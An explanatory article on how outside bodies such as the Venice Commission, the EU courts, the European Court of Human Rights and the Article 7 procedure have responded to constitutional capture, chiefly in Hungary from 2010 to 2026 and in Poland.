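# External guarantors against domestic constitutional capture

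## Capturing a constitution by its own amendment rules, and who outside can object

Constitutional capture means changing a state's constitution, or the courts and offices that guard it, so that the party in power becomes hard to remove or check. This can be done legally, because nearly every constitution allows a large enough majority to amend it, and a party that wins such a majority can change the rules under which its rivals compete. Hungary is the best-known recent case. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, replaced the constitution, and stayed in office until voters defeated it in April 2026.

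Capture weakens the domestic bodies that would ordinarily resist it, especially constitutional courts, so its opponents look for help abroad. An external guarantor is a body outside the state whose task is to protect the state's constitutional order through advice, judgments, money or membership rules. Most of the European evidence on whether such bodies work comes from what they did in Hungary and Poland. The same evidence bears on a newer worry that a party with a lead in artificial intelligence, or in the money and persuasion that AI can supply, might use that lead to win the seats needed to amend the constitution.

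### Amendment thresholds

An amendment threshold is the vote required to amend a constitution. The most common thresholds are three-fifths and two-thirds of the legislature's members, according to *Constitutional Amendment Procedures* (Böckenförde, 2017), a guide for people who draft constitutions. Böckenförde concedes that these figures are somewhat arbitrary and that 65 or 70 per cent would do as well. The threshold matters because a government usually holds more than half of the seats but less than two-thirds, so it has to win over some of the opposition before it can change the basic rules.

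Whether a majority is counted from the votes cast or from the whole membership can decide if an amendment passes. Suppose that in a chamber of 100 members, 60 vote for an amendment, 20 vote against and 20 abstain. The amendment has three-quarters of the votes cast but is seven votes short of two-thirds of the membership. In Poland, an amendment needs two-thirds of the votes cast in the Sejm, the lower house, and an absolute majority in the Senate. Changes to the basic principles of the republic, to rights or to the amendment procedure must also wait at least 60 days after their first reading, and the president, the Senate or a fifth of the deputies can then demand a referendum.

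In the Netherlands, parliament must approve an amendment twice, with a general election in between and a two-thirds majority the second time, so voters have a chance to throw out the amendment's supporters before it takes effect. More than 70 constitutions prohibit amending some of their provisions. Israel's rules are among the least strict. The Knesset can pass a Basic Law by simple majority, though *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments* records a few exceptions, including a rule that the Knesset can extend its own term only if 80 of its 120 members agree.

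How well an amendment threshold protects the opposition depends on the electoral system. In Böckenförde's comparison, two-thirds is much harder to reach in the Netherlands, where many parties share the seats in proportion to their votes, than in Saint Lucia, where voters elect a small parliament by plurality. Hungary combines the two methods. Under the system described in the Venice Commission and OSCE/ODIHR's *Joint Opinion on the 2020 Amendments to Electoral Legislation* (2021), voters elect 106 members by plurality in single-member constituencies and 93 from national lists. Two-thirds of those 199 seats is 133, so a party that won every constituency would need only 27 list seats. Where several parties divide the opposition vote, a party can win a constituency with well under half of the ballots.

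The Venice Commission is an advisory body of constitutional lawyers, and ODIHR is the elections and human rights office of the OSCE, a separate security organisation. Their joint opinion also dealt with governments that already have the votes to amend the constitution. A qualified majority exists to make the ruling parties and the opposition seek agreement, and in their view this "legitimate aim would be frustrated" if a coalition with enough seats did not even try. That seems right as political ethics but is weak as law, because a two-thirds rule by itself does not oblige a party with two-thirds of the seats to talk to anyone. The two bodies also did not regard a popular vote as a substitute for agreement in parliament. Their *Joint Opinion on the Draft Law* amending Kyrgyzstan's constitution recalled their earlier warnings against constitutional referendums without a prior qualified majority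 in parliament.

### Two routes to capture

David Landau, an American constitutional scholar, gave the practice its usual academic name in *Abusive Constitutionalism* (2013). He defines it as the use of constitutional amendment or replacement to make a state significantly less democratic, judged by how evenly government and opposition compete at elections and how well the state protects the rights of individuals and minorities. The resulting state typically still holds elections, but the opposition struggles to win them. Landau observes that amendment thresholds outside the United States tend to be fairly low, and that ruling parties meet even demanding ones surprisingly often.

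Dixon and Landau (2022) point out in *Healing Liberal Democracies* that the method a party uses depends largely on its strength in parliament. In Hungary, Fidesz had the votes to amend the constitution, and it first cut back the constitutional court's jurisdiction and then replaced the whole text. Hungary had no stricter rule for replacement than for amendment because it had never adopted a permanent constitution after its transition to democracy. Poland's ruling party lacked the supermajority to amend, so it remade the judiciary by passing ordinary statutes and disregarding unwritten norms.

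An outsider can criticise a statute on domestic legal grounds more easily than a constitutional amendment, because a statute ranks below the constitution. When a Polish statute breached the Polish constitution, a critic in Brussels or Strasbourg could cite the relevant article and side with Polish law against the Polish government. A valid amendment becomes part of the constitution and removes the text a critic would have cited against it. Some countries limit what an amendment can do. Germany places basic human rights beyond amendment, and India's Supreme Court holds that no amendment may destroy the constitution's basic structure. Elsewhere, the critic has to appeal to something outside domestic law, either a treaty the state has signed or a general idea of what democracy requires.

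International law has been slow to supply that standard. Many regional organisations have "democracy clauses", which penalise governments that come to power by unconstitutional means. Landau argues that these clauses work tolerably against military coups but poorly against a party that follows the amendment procedure. The new constitution will also contain many provisions that are ordinary in established democracies, so each article may look harmless on its own.

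Landau reports that both Fidesz and Hugo Chávez, who replaced Venezuela's constitution, seemed wary of openly illegal acts. He thinks both would probably have obeyed tougher rules for replacing a constitution had any existed. A party that takes such care to stay within the law presumably benefits from appearing to act legally, and a credible outside body can deny it some of that benefit.

### The guarantors

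The two European organisations that matter most are the Council of Europe and the European Union. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg, and is not part of the EU. The EU has two bodies with similar names: the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member governments vote, and the European Council, where the presidents and prime ministers meet.

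| Body | Organisation | What it can do about capture |
|---|---|---|
| Venice Commission | Council of Europe | Publish legal opinions, which do not bind |
| European Court of Human Rights (the Strasbourg court) | Council of Europe | Give binding judgments under the European Convention on Human Rights |
| Court of Justice, in Luxembourg | EU | Give binding judgments on EU law |
| European Commission | EU | Sue a member state in the Court of Justice (an infringement action) |
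| Council of the EU | EU | Suspend payments to a member state or, at the last stage of the Article 7 procedure, its voting rights |
| European Council | EU | Decide whether a serious and persistent breach of EU values exists, without which no suspension of votes can follow |

The Venice Commission has the widest remit but the least power. It can examine a whole constitution, and it had adopted a general *Report on Constitutional Amendment* (2010) in December 2009, before Fidesz won its majority. Its opinion on Hungary's 2020 electoral changes came ten months after parliament passed them. The government submitted the bill on the night of 10 November 2020, during a state of emergency, and parliament passed it in December. A committee chair in the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly asked for an opinion the following February, and the commission adopted one in mid-October. The commission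 and OSCE/ODIHR objected that a party would now have to field candidates in 71 constituencies, up from 27, before it could run a national list, which they thought favoured the incumbents. They also regretted that Hungary had ignored their 2012 advice to seek broad consensus on electoral law.

The European courts can issue binding judgments, but they must wait for a case that falls under their treaties. The Strasbourg court mostly hears individuals who say that a state has violated their rights and who have already tried the domestic courts. It may rule for a judge who was removed from her post without ruling on the constitutional design that led to her removal. The Court of Justice can rule against a state only for breaching EU law, and constitutions are mostly a national matter. The other member governments can withhold a state's EU funds or voting rights, but they must first agree among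 themselves.

### Why a state would accept outside judges

Governments have little obvious reason to create an international court that can rule against them. Andrew Moravcsik's *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000) examines why some did, using the negotiations of 1949–50 that produced the European Convention. He compared governments' positions on whether states must accept the court's jurisdiction and whether individuals could bring complaints, two points that would decide whether the system had force. Newly established democracies wanted binding commitments, while long-established ones joined dictatorships in opposing them. This counts against the explanations that great powers imposed the system or that old democracies spread it out of conviction, because in either case states such as Britain should have led the way.

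Moravcsik explains governments' acceptance of outside courts by self-interest. A government that accepts one bears a "sovereignty cost", since the court may strike down laws the government likes, but it gains some protection against whoever governs next. Old democracies gain little from this protection because their institutions already look safe, while a new democracy with strong enemies at home may find it worth the loss of control. He calls the tactic "locking in" democracy, and the dangers he lists include elected governments that subvert democracy from within, as in interwar Italy and Germany. The tactic works partly because a ruling from abroad alerts voters and neighbouring states that something is wrong.

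The theory fits constitutional capture well. A party with two-thirds of the seats can meet a two-thirds rule on its own, but a treaty still binds it unless it leaves the organisation or defies the court. However, Moravcsik's evidence concerns why governments signed. His examples of compliance, such as wiretapping, the treatment of prisoners and the exclusion of homosexuals from the British armed forces, are matters where governments gave way on a particular policy. None of them had to give up its hold on power, which a judgment against capture may require.

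Jon Pevehouse, a political scientist, argued in *Democracy from Above* (2005) that regional organisations can change what groups able to wreck democracy, such as business elites and the military, stand to lose or gain from it. He found a statistical association between regional organisations and democratisation, and traced the causes in Hungary, Peru, Greece, Paraguay, Guatemala and Turkey. He explains the transition to democracy and its long-term survival with separate theories, and constitutional capture threatens its survival. Hungary shows the difficulty, because five years after the book came out the danger there came from the winner of a free election, who already held the power that a general would have had to seize. Palestini, in *Regional democracy protection*, is more pessimistic. He considers regional organisations ill-equipped to deal with the sources of most democratic crises,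 which he finds in tensions between global capitalism and national government, and he notes that undemocratic states belonging to several organisations can shop around among them.

### The democratic objection

If voters give one party two-thirds of the seats, and the party amends the constitution exactly as the constitution allows, on what authority can a judge in Luxembourg or an official in Brussels object? The country's voters did not choose these people and cannot dismiss them. Böckenförde reports a similar complaint about domestic courts, that reviewing amendments sets an unelected body above the people's power to make their own constitution. The complaint is stronger against foreign judges and officials. Despite his interest in the Strasbourg system, Moravcsik grants that it challenges "liberal ideals of direct democratic legitimacy and self-determination".

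Dixon and Landau mention three good reasons to change a constitution: to keep up with new circumstances, to let majorities respond to courts whose reading of the text they reject, and to renew the people's consent to it. A guarantor that treated every amendment by a dominant party as an attack would protect old arrangements, including bad ones, from voters who wanted to remove them.

The usual reply is that voters lend power on the understanding that they can take it back, and capture interferes with this. Bánkuti, Halmai and Scheppele write in *Hungary's Illiberal Turn* (2012) that Hungary's new order let the governing party put loyalists into long-term posts with vetoes over what later governments might do. Landau and Dixon add in *Constraining Constitutional Change* (2015) that formal changes to a constitution are often hard to reverse. A supermajority elected once can thus bind later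 majorities for many years without their agreement, and an outsider who objects is defending those future voters.

This reply justifies outside objections to changes in electoral law, the courts, the media and the offices that supervise them, but not to a government's policy on taxes or the family. It also depends on whether the change really does make the government harder to vote out, and Hungary's record can be used to argue either way. Voters did remove Orbán, but only after sixteen years, under a system in which parliament had become, in the words of the constitutional scholar Gábor Attila Tóth in *Gábor Attila Tóth and Ellen Hinsey in Dialogue*, "nothing other than an automatic voting machine". A lost election also does not remove officials whose terms outlast it. On balance, the reply succeeds against changes that tilt elections or disable the courts, provided that the guarantor can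 show the damage.

### Four questions for each case

An outside body needs the authority to act. A court needs jurisdiction and a suitable complaint, and an EU institution needs a power that the treaties confer. This authority is hardest to establish when an amendment is valid, because the objector cannot rely on the country's own constitution.

An external guarantor may act too late, because a party with the necessary votes can change a constitution in weeks. Once new judges and officials are in place, they have terms of office and legal protections, and a later ruling has to undo appointments that an earlier one might have prevented.

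An external guarantor's influence depends partly on whether it can impose consequences that matter to the people in power. An opinion may embarrass a government that cares about its reputation, and a binding judgment may sway one that generally obeys courts. But a government that expects to lose office if it complies will need to face a very severe penalty for refusing.

Finally, a guarantor may find it hard to be even-handed, because governments can use the same tools to capture a constitution or to repair it. India's Janata government used amendments in 1977 to reverse many of those that Indira Gandhi had made during the emergency. In Ecuador, after a referendum in 2018, a temporary council removed all nine justices of the constitutional court on the ground that the previous president had chosen them to serve his interests. The former president's supporters called it a coup. Dixon and Landau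 conclude that such measures have to be judged by their effects on democracy in the particular country, since the label "court-packing" fits both capture and repair. Their advice is sensible, but it leaves a guarantor a good deal of discretion, and the losing party will suspect bias.

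## Hungary 2010–2016: a two-thirds majority rewrites the constitution

### From 53 per cent of the vote to a new constitution

In the April 2010 election, Fidesz and its small ally, the Christian Democratic People's Party, won about 53 per cent of the list vote and 263 of the 386 seats then in parliament. This gave them 68 per cent of the seats, just over the two-thirds needed to amend the constitution.

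Since 1995 the constitution had required four-fifths of the members of parliament to agree on the procedure for drafting a new constitution, so that no single camp could run the process alone. But the rule did not cover its own repeal. Two-thirds of the members could delete it like any other clause, and the governing majority did so in 2010.

A parliamentary committee started work on a new text in July 2010, but its concept paper became only a working document. Members of the two governing parties wrote their own draft and introduced it on 14 March 2011. Parliament adopted it on 18 April with the governing coalition's votes. The president signed it on 25 April, and the new constitution, called the Fundamental Law, took effect on 1 January 2012. Meanwhile, the majority had amended the old constitution more than ten times, according to the Venice Commission's *Opinion on the new Constitution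 of Hungary* (2011).

### What the majority changed

Some of the changes were in the Fundamental Law itself and others in the statutes that parliament passed to carry it out.

| Subject | Before | From 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Court | 11 judges, with nine-year terms | 15 judges, with twelve-year terms |
| President of the Constitutional Court | The judges chose one of their own number | Parliament elects the president by two-thirds |
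| Retirement age of ordinary judges | 70 | The general retirement age, then 62 |
| Management of the courts | A National Council of Justice, under the president of the Supreme Court | The president of a new National Judicial Office, whom parliament elects |
| Ombudsmen | Four | One, with a separate authority for data protection |

Parliament added judges to the Constitutional Court and also reduced its powers. An amendment of November 2010 barred the court from striking down budget and tax laws except on a few grounds, such as human dignity, data protection and freedom of religion. The right to property was not among them, so a confiscatory tax could survive review. The Fundamental Law kept this restriction for as long as the state's debt exceeded half of GDP, and the Venice Commission expected debt to stay above that level for the foreseeable future.

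A cardinal law is a statute that parliament can pass or amend only with the votes of two-thirds of the members present. Hungary had such laws before 2010, and France, Croatia and Albania have something similar. But the Fundamental Law used them far more widely, referring to them over 50 times on subjects including the courts, the media, family policy, taxation and pensions. A party with two-thirds of the seats could write its policy on these subjects into cardinal laws, and a later government with, say, 55 per cent of the seats would lack the votes to change it. The Venice Commission warned that the more subjects a constitution treats in this way, "the less significance will future elections have".

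### The Venice Commission's advice in 2011

The government consulted the Venice Commission during the drafting, but only on three legal questions, one of which was whether to incorporate parts of the EU's charter of rights. The commission replied in March 2011 without a draft to review, and also criticised the tight timetable and the lack of public debate. At the request of a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, it adopted a full opinion in mid-June, almost two months after Hungary's president had signed the constitution.

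In its opinion, the Venice Commission welcomed the adoption of a modern constitution based on democracy and the rule of law, and noted that the drafters had drawn on the Polish, Finnish, Swiss and Austrian texts. It asked Hungary to confine cardinal laws to fields with a strong case for a two-thirds vote, and to clarify the Constitutional Court's powers over financial legislation. It also worried about the ordinary courts, where some 300 of the most experienced judges would have to retire within a year, which might "open the way for undue influence on the composition of the judiciary". The commission asked whether renaming the Supreme Court the Kúria, its historical name, would lead to a new court president.

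On 5 July 2011 the European Parliament called on Hungary to follow this advice, by 331 votes to 274, according to Diritti Comparati's *The new Hungarian Constitution and Europe*. The next day the government assured the Venice Commission in writing that it would not use the transitional rules to unduly shorten the terms of people elected under the old system. *The case of the Hungarian Government with the Venice Commission* (2011), a review by the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group in Budapest, found that there had been no meaningful debate on the opinion in Hungary and that it had no official Hungarian translation.

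The government's assurance to the Venice Commission lasted less than six months. On 30 December 2011 parliament adopted Transitional Provisions and declared them part of the Fundamental Law. They ended the terms of the Supreme Court's president and the data protection commissioner, and fixed the dates on which older judges had to leave. The Commission had seen the threat to the Supreme Court's president early enough to obtain the assurance but could not enforce it, so anyone who wanted to challenge the changes had to go to court.

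### The judges' retirement age

No EU statute laid down how a member state must organise its judiciary, so in 2012 the European Commission had no obvious legal basis for suing Hungary over judicial independence as such. Instead, the Commission used a 2000 EU directive prohibiting age discrimination at work to challenge Hungary's rule forcing judges to retire at 62.

Case C-286/12 moved quickly by the standards of international litigation. The European Commission sent its first formal letter on 17 January 2012 and filed suit on 7 June, and the Court of Justice of the European Union decided the case under an expedited procedure on 6 November. Hungary argued that judges had previously enjoyed a privilege, because other public employees could not stay in their jobs until 70 and some judges drew a salary and a pension at the same time. Hungary also said that the change would open senior posts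 to a middle generation of lawyers, according to the Court's judgment in *European Commission v Hungary* (2012).

The court accepted that a uniform retirement age and a better balance of ages were legitimate aims, but found that the law served neither properly. *The radical lowering of the retirement age for Hungarian judges* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2012) explains that the people affected had expected to work until 70 and were losing at least 30 per cent of their income with no time to prepare. Hungary was lowering their retirement age by eight years at once, while it planned to raise the general pension age from 62 to 65 over eight years. The better balance of ages would not last either, because eight age groups would leave in 2012 and only one in 2013, so young lawyers would find many vacancies for a year and very few after that.

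Hungary's Constitutional Court had reached a similar result on 16 July 2012, on grounds closer to the real complaint. It held that such an abrupt change violated the principle that a government may not remove judges at will, and it annulled the statutory provisions. Seven of its 15 judges dissented, as Diritti Comparati's *The final blow to the Hungarian law lowering judges' retirement age* notes. Orbán made light of the later ruling from Luxembourg because it concerned a law that no longer existed, according to *On age discrimination and beating dead dogs* (2013), a law journal commentary. The Constitutional Court had indeed annulled the provisions, but the first group of judges had had to leave on 30 June, before it ruled.

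Neither ruling automatically reinstated the judges. JURIST's *EU official* (2013) reported that the EU's justice commissioner, Viviane Reding, was still complaining in April 2013 that Hungary had not reinstated them. A new law that took effect that month lowered the retirement age gradually, to 65 by 2023. It gave judges who had already left 30 days to choose between returning to work with back pay, taking a stand-by post on a reduced income, or accepting a year's salary as compensation. Those who had run a court or a division could return to that position only if it was still vacant, and by then most such posts had been filled.

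This exception was the most important part of the settlement. In a joint statement of April 2011, Hungary's senior judges had counted 228 colleagues who would have to leave first, 121 of whom ran courts or supervised other judges. People in these positions influence the careers of the judges below them. The new head of the National Judicial Office, whom the two-thirds majority had chosen, could appoint both judges and court leaders, so the reform allowed one official to replace much of the judiciary's management within a year. An age discrimination case could secure back pay for the people who had lost their jobs, but it gave no one a reason to ask who should run the courts.

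The case ended well as an employment dispute. The European Commission (2013) closed it that November, saying that Hungary had taken the necessary measures. The Commission estimated that around 274 judges and prosecutors were affected, although the court presidents had given 274 as the figure for judges alone.

### The Fourth Amendment

The Constitutional Court still ruled against the government in 2012, though narrowly. At the end of that year it annulled much of the Transitional Provisions because parliament had not properly made them part of the constitution. The governing majority responded on 11 March 2013 by passing the Fourth Amendment, which wrote several provisions that the court had struck down into the Fundamental Law.

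When the constitutional court rejects a statute, a government with a supermajority can amend the constitution instead of changing the statute. The Fourth Amendment did this for a definition of the family based on marriage and parenthood, penalties for sleeping in public places, limits on political advertising, and parliament's power to decide which churches the state would recognise. It also restored the power of the head of the National Judicial Office to move cases between courts. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Non-Execution of Domestic and International Court Judgments in Hungary* describes overruling the court by amendment as the majority's systematic practice.

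Another clause limited the court to checking whether parliament had followed the correct procedure in passing an amendment, so it could not consider the content. A further clause voided all the court's decisions from before 2012, though their past legal effects stood. *Main concerns regarding the 4th Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2013), an analysis by campaigners, concluded that this practically banned references to the case law built up since the end of communism. Those two decades of precedents on rights had been among the court's main means of resisting a government.

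The Council of Europe's secretary general and the Hungarian government both asked the Venice Commission for an opinion, which it adopted on 14 June 2013, three months after the vote. The opinion was much harsher than the commission's 2011 opinion. According to the Council of Europe's *Venice Commission opinion critical of Hungary's constitutional changes* (2013), the commission concluded that the amendment entrenched the problematic position of the head of the National Judicial Office and seriously undermined constitutional review. It also welcomed the government's stated readiness to make revisions.

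Outside pressure had an effect, at least on provisions that the majority could do without. In September 2013 a Fifth Amendment abolished the power to transfer cases, allowed some political advertising on commercial channels and removed a clause permitting special taxes to pay for adverse court judgments. It did not restore the Constitutional Court's old precedents, and the Court still could not review the content of amendments.

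### The data protection commissioner

András Jóri began a six-year term as Hungary's data protection commissioner in September 2008. The Transitional Provisions ended his term on 31 December 2011, and a new authority took over his work the next day. The president had appointed its head for nine years on the prime minister's proposal. The European Commission sued Hungary under an EU directive that required data protection authorities to act "with complete independence".

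Hungary's defence raised the central legal difficulty about capture by amendment. It argued that the constitution-making authority had made the decision, so no ordinary law could have provided otherwise. It added that a member state may choose the form of its supervisory bodies, and that independence concerns how an official works rather than who holds the office. Hungary also argued that it could not obey a judgment against it, because removing the new head early would repeat the offence it was accused of.

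The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected all of Hungary's arguments in *Commission v Hungary* (C-288/12), decided on 8 April 2014. It held that a member state cannot rely on its own law, "even its constitutional system", to excuse a breach of EU law. If governments could end a supervisor's term by redesigning the office, every supervisor would have a reason to please them in advance, which the court called "prior compliance". Hungary was free to create a new authority but had to let Jóri serve out his term, particularly because the old and new bodies did essentially the same job.

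This was the most useful ruling of the period for an outsider objecting to a valid amendment, because even a majority large enough to amend the constitution cannot repeal an EU directive. The ruling helps only where a directive exists, however. The EU had one on data protection, but none on the size of a constitutional court or on the laws that a parliament may reserve for a two-thirds vote.

The victory also did little for Jóri, whose original term would have ended less than six months after the judgment. When the Court of Justice finds an infringement, it declares that the state has broken EU law and leaves the state to choose how to comply. If the European Commission thinks the state has not done enough, it can bring a second case and ask for fines. The court refused Hungary's request to declare the new head's position unaffected, but it did not order his removal, and he kept the post.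 The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union's *The Hungarian data protection authority was conceived in sin* objected that an institution created by a breach of independence could not remedy that breach. The criticism is fair, but Hungary's point about the new head also had some merit, because reinstating Jóri would have meant cutting short a second official's protected term.

### The chief judge who lost his post

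András Baka had spent 17 years as a judge in Strasbourg before the Hungarian parliament elected him to a six-year term as president of the Supreme Court in June 2009. He also headed the National Council of Justice, and in that role the law required him to comment on bills that affected the courts. During 2011 he criticised the new retirement age, a law annulling convictions from the riots of 2006, and the plan for the National Judicial Office. On 3 November he told parliament that the head of that office would have powers "unparalleled in contemporary Europe".

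Politicians from the governing side had said in April and October that only the Supreme Court's name would change. Between 19 and 23 November, members of the majority introduced several proposals to end Baka's term. Parliament also required candidates to lead the Kúria to have served at least five years as a judge in Hungary. Time on an international court did not count, so Baka was ineligible. He lost the presidency on 1 January 2012, three and a half years early, and stayed at the Kúria as head of one of its civil divisions.

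The European Convention on Human Rights contains no right to hold public office, so Baka had to show that the government had violated another right. He said that the government had punished him for his opinions and that he could not challenge his removal in any court. A seven-judge chamber unanimously agreed with him in May 2014, and the government took the case to the Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 judges.

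In *Baka v. Hungary* (2016), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights also found for Baka on both points. It held that the whole sequence of events gave enough evidence of a link between his criticism and his removal that the government had to disprove it. The government said that his job had been mostly managerial and had ceased to exist when parliament divided it. The judges replied that the management role had been added to the Supreme Court presidency, and that if Baka was fit to do both jobs, he was presumably still fit to do one. They also thought that his removal must have discouraged other judges from speaking about reforms.

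Hungary's Constitutional Court had decided a closely related case differently. In March 2013 it rejected, by eight votes to seven, a complaint from the Supreme Court's vice-president, who had lost his position in the same way. The majority held that a full reorganisation of the courts justified the change. The Strasbourg court, by contrast, asked why parliament had acted, which is the kind of scrutiny outside judges can add.

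But the Strasbourg judgment came on 23 June 2016, more than four years after Baka applied and a year after his term would have ended. He received compensation but did not get his post back. Parliament had elected Péter Darák in December 2011 to lead the Kúria, and by the time of the judgment he was in the fifth year of a nine-year term.

Full compliance with all three European judgments would still have left most of the new order in place, because they concerned only the tenure of some judges and prosecutors, one data protection commissioner and one court president. The Venice Commission had advised on the four extra seats on the Constitutional Court, the ban on reviewing tax laws and the spread of cardinal laws, but neither European court ruled on these changes because none gave it an obvious case.

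### Hungary's defence

The government had a stronger case for its new constitution than critics sometimes acknowledge. It had won a free election under rules it had not written, and the old constitution was temporary, according to its preamble. Parliament adopted the new constitution with the majority the old one required. Many of the new provisions had counterparts elsewhere in Europe, and the Venice Commission accepted that political bodies commonly choose the president of a constitutional court.

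Hungary also pointed to its cooperation with the Venice Commission. In its reply to the opinion on the Fourth Amendment, the Hungarian Government (2013) noted that the commission had adopted 12 opinions on its constitutional reforms in three years. The foreign minister had himself requested the latest one. In *The Venice Commission modified its draft opinion*, the Hungarian Ministry of Foreign Affairs claimed that the commission had dropped several criticisms after receiving detailed explanations, and it published a marked-up copy to show the differences.

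The government also made real concessions, so it did not simply ignore outside bodies. In April 2012, before the European Commission had gone to court, parliament amended the rules on dismissing the head of the new data protection authority, which satisfied the Commission on that point. The retirement law of 2013 and the Fifth Amendment were also concessions.

Hungary's concessions left its appointees in charge of the courts and the data protection authority. It paid compensation, lengthened transition periods and gave up powers it could manage without. The 12 opinions in three years show how often Hungary talked to the Venice Commission, but also how fast it was legislating. Acting legally answers the charge that Hungary broke the rules, but it does little to answer Baka's complaint that the majority used lawful powers to punish him, after the government had promised the Venice Commission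 that it would not do so.

### Judgments still waiting

A Strasbourg judgment usually requires a state to compensate the applicant and to change whatever law or practice caused the violation, so that others do not suffer it. The Committee of Ministers, in which the Council of Europe's member governments sit, supervises both. The Committee calls a judgment "leading" if it reveals a new problem in a country, and "repetitive" if it concerns a problem already identified.

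Hungary has the worst record in the EU for implementing leading judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. In January 2025, 74 per cent of those from the previous ten years still awaited implementation, according to re:constitution's *Non-Implementation Reports*. An earlier count by the Hungarian Helsinki Committee put the share at 81 per cent. re:constitution also found that 84.6 per cent of the Court of Justice's rule-of-law judgments with which Hungary had not complied had been pending for over two years.

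Hungary's record looks much better when measured by closed cases. *Romania manages to close 'repetitive' European court rulings* reports that Hungary closed 98 Strasbourg cases in 2025, more than any state except Romania. This is compatible with the worse figures, because four-fifths of all the cases that states closed that year were repetitive, and a state can close many of those without a major reform.

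Baka's case is among those still open. By April 2026 the Committee of Ministers had adopted nine decisions on it, including an interim resolution in 2022, and Hungary had still not changed the relevant laws, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *NGO communication under Rule 9(2)* (2026). Parliament could still remove a president of the Kúria without effective review by an independent judicial body. In March 2026 the Orbán government submitted a plan that mentioned a draft amendment, but the Hungarian Helsinki Committee could not tell whether the draft dealt with the removal of the Kúria's president, judges' freedom of speech or both. A short statute could have settled the matter at any time in ten years.

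Judges who spoke out continued to run risks. In November 2024 the Kúria's president suspended the leadership powers of András Kovács, a judge who had criticised how the court allocated its cases. Kovács sued in Budapest, won in March 2025 and again on appeal in June, and returned to his position as acting head of a panel. Domestic courts thus reinstated him within about a year, while Strasbourg had been unable to get Baka reinstated in four. This was partly because an ordinary Hungarian court can annul an administrative order but not a constitutional provision.

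The government that took office in May 2026 inherited the unimplemented judgments, and the one in Baka's case is awkward for it. The safeguards that the judgment requires would protect the president of the Kúria from a new majority, as they would have protected Baka from the old one. According to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, the president at the time of the election had sided more with Orbán's government than with his fellow judges.

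## Article 7: the EU's procedure for suspending a member's vote

Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union allows the other member states to judge whether a government endangers the Union's founding values, which include democracy and the rule of law. They may examine matters that otherwise belong to national law, such as the make-up of a constitutional court, whereas each European judgment against Hungary needed a directive or a Convention right that happened to cover the dispute. As a last resort, they can suspend the state's votes in the Council. EU institutions have opened the procedure twice, against Poland in 2017 and Hungary in 2018, and neither case went further than hearings.

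### The stages and the votes they need

The member states agreed on Article 7 in the Treaty of Amsterdam of 1997, while former communist countries were preparing to join. When the far-right Freedom Party entered Austria's government in 2000, the other 14 members restricted bilateral contacts with Vienna without using Article 7. They lifted these measures after seven months, and the episode left governments wary of judging a fellow member. The Treaty of Nice then added a warning stage that lets the Council act before a breach has happened.

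| Finding or decision | Who may propose it | Who decides | Votes needed with one of 27 states accused | Votes that can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear risk of a serious breach | Nine states, Parliament or the Commission | Council | 21 of 26 | 6 |
| Serious and persistent breach | Nine states or the Commission | European Council | No vote against | 1 |
| Suspension of rights | The treaty names no proposer | Council | 19 of 26, with 65 per cent of their population | 8, or states with over 35 per cent of the population |

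These numbers follow from Article 354 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the second of the EU's two main treaties. It excludes the accused state from both the vote and the total, which leaves 26 governments. Four-fifths of 26 is 20.8, so 21 governments must vote for a finding of clear risk, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. In the European Council, an abstention does not block a finding, but a single vote against does. Suspending rights requires 72 per cent of the 26 governments, which is 19. Parliament must also consent to both findings, by two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all its members.

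The Council has to hear the accused government before it finds a clear risk. It may also send recommendations, but only by the same four-fifths vote. No stage has a deadline. A state that loses its votes remains bound by EU law, and the treaties contain no power to expel it. Politicians decide whether there is a breach, and the Court of Justice can check only whether the institutions followed the procedure.

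Article 354 removes only the accused state's own vote, so two governments under scrutiny can each vote in the other's case. If 25 governments voted to find a serious and persistent breach in Poland and Hungary alone voted against, the finding would fail, and Poland could block a finding against Hungary in the same way. Orbán said in 2017 that Hungary would block sanctions against Poland, and the Polish government gave Hungary a matching assurance in 2018.

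Kim Lane Scheppele, a scholar of constitutional law, suggested in 2016 that the EU proceed against Poland and Hungary at once, so that neither could vote. Article 354 makes this doubtful, because it excludes from the vote the representative of "the Member State in question", in the singular. The two states' pact to protect each other lapsed when Poland changed government in December 2023. But within weeks Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, said that he would not agree to punish Hungary either.

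### Poland, 2017–2024

The European Commission proposed a finding of clear risk against Poland on 20 December 2017. Ministers heard the Polish government several times over the following years but never voted. On 29 May 2024 the Commission withdrew its proposal, less than six months after a coalition under Donald Tusk replaced the Law and Justice party.

Genovese (2026), in *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary*, writes that the new coalition had brought Poland back into line with the Commission's requests on judicial independence. This gives the coalition too much credit. In May 2024 the Tusk government had planned reforms but had not yet enacted most of them, and the president, an ally of Law and Justice, could veto the bills. The Commission closed the case largely because the government had changed and had promised reforms. Hungary's new leaders could reasonably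 expect the same treatment.

### Hungary since 2018

Parliament opened the Hungarian case on 12 September 2018 by 448 votes to 197, with 48 abstentions. Hungary disputed the result, arguing that abstentions should count as votes cast. Counting them would have lowered the share in favour from 69 per cent to just under 65 per cent, below the required two-thirds. In June 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that abstentions do not count.

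Parliament's proposal listed twelve areas of concern. They ranged from the constitutional and electoral system to academic freedom and the rights of migrants, according to the background brief for the Council of the EU's *General Affairs Council* (2026). The Council held its first hearing a year after the proposal and its ninth on 21 October 2025. It never voted on whether there was a clear risk, and it sent Hungary no recommendations, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Flash Report on the Article 7 Procedure* (2026).

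In November 2025 Parliament adopted a further resolution on Hungary by 415 votes to 193, with 28 abstentions. Parliament's *Existence of a clear risk of a serious breach by Hungary* summarises its argument that any more delay would be a violation of the rule of law by the Council itself. Parliament also asked the Commission and the member states to move directly to the second stage, which the treaty permits but Parliament cannot start.

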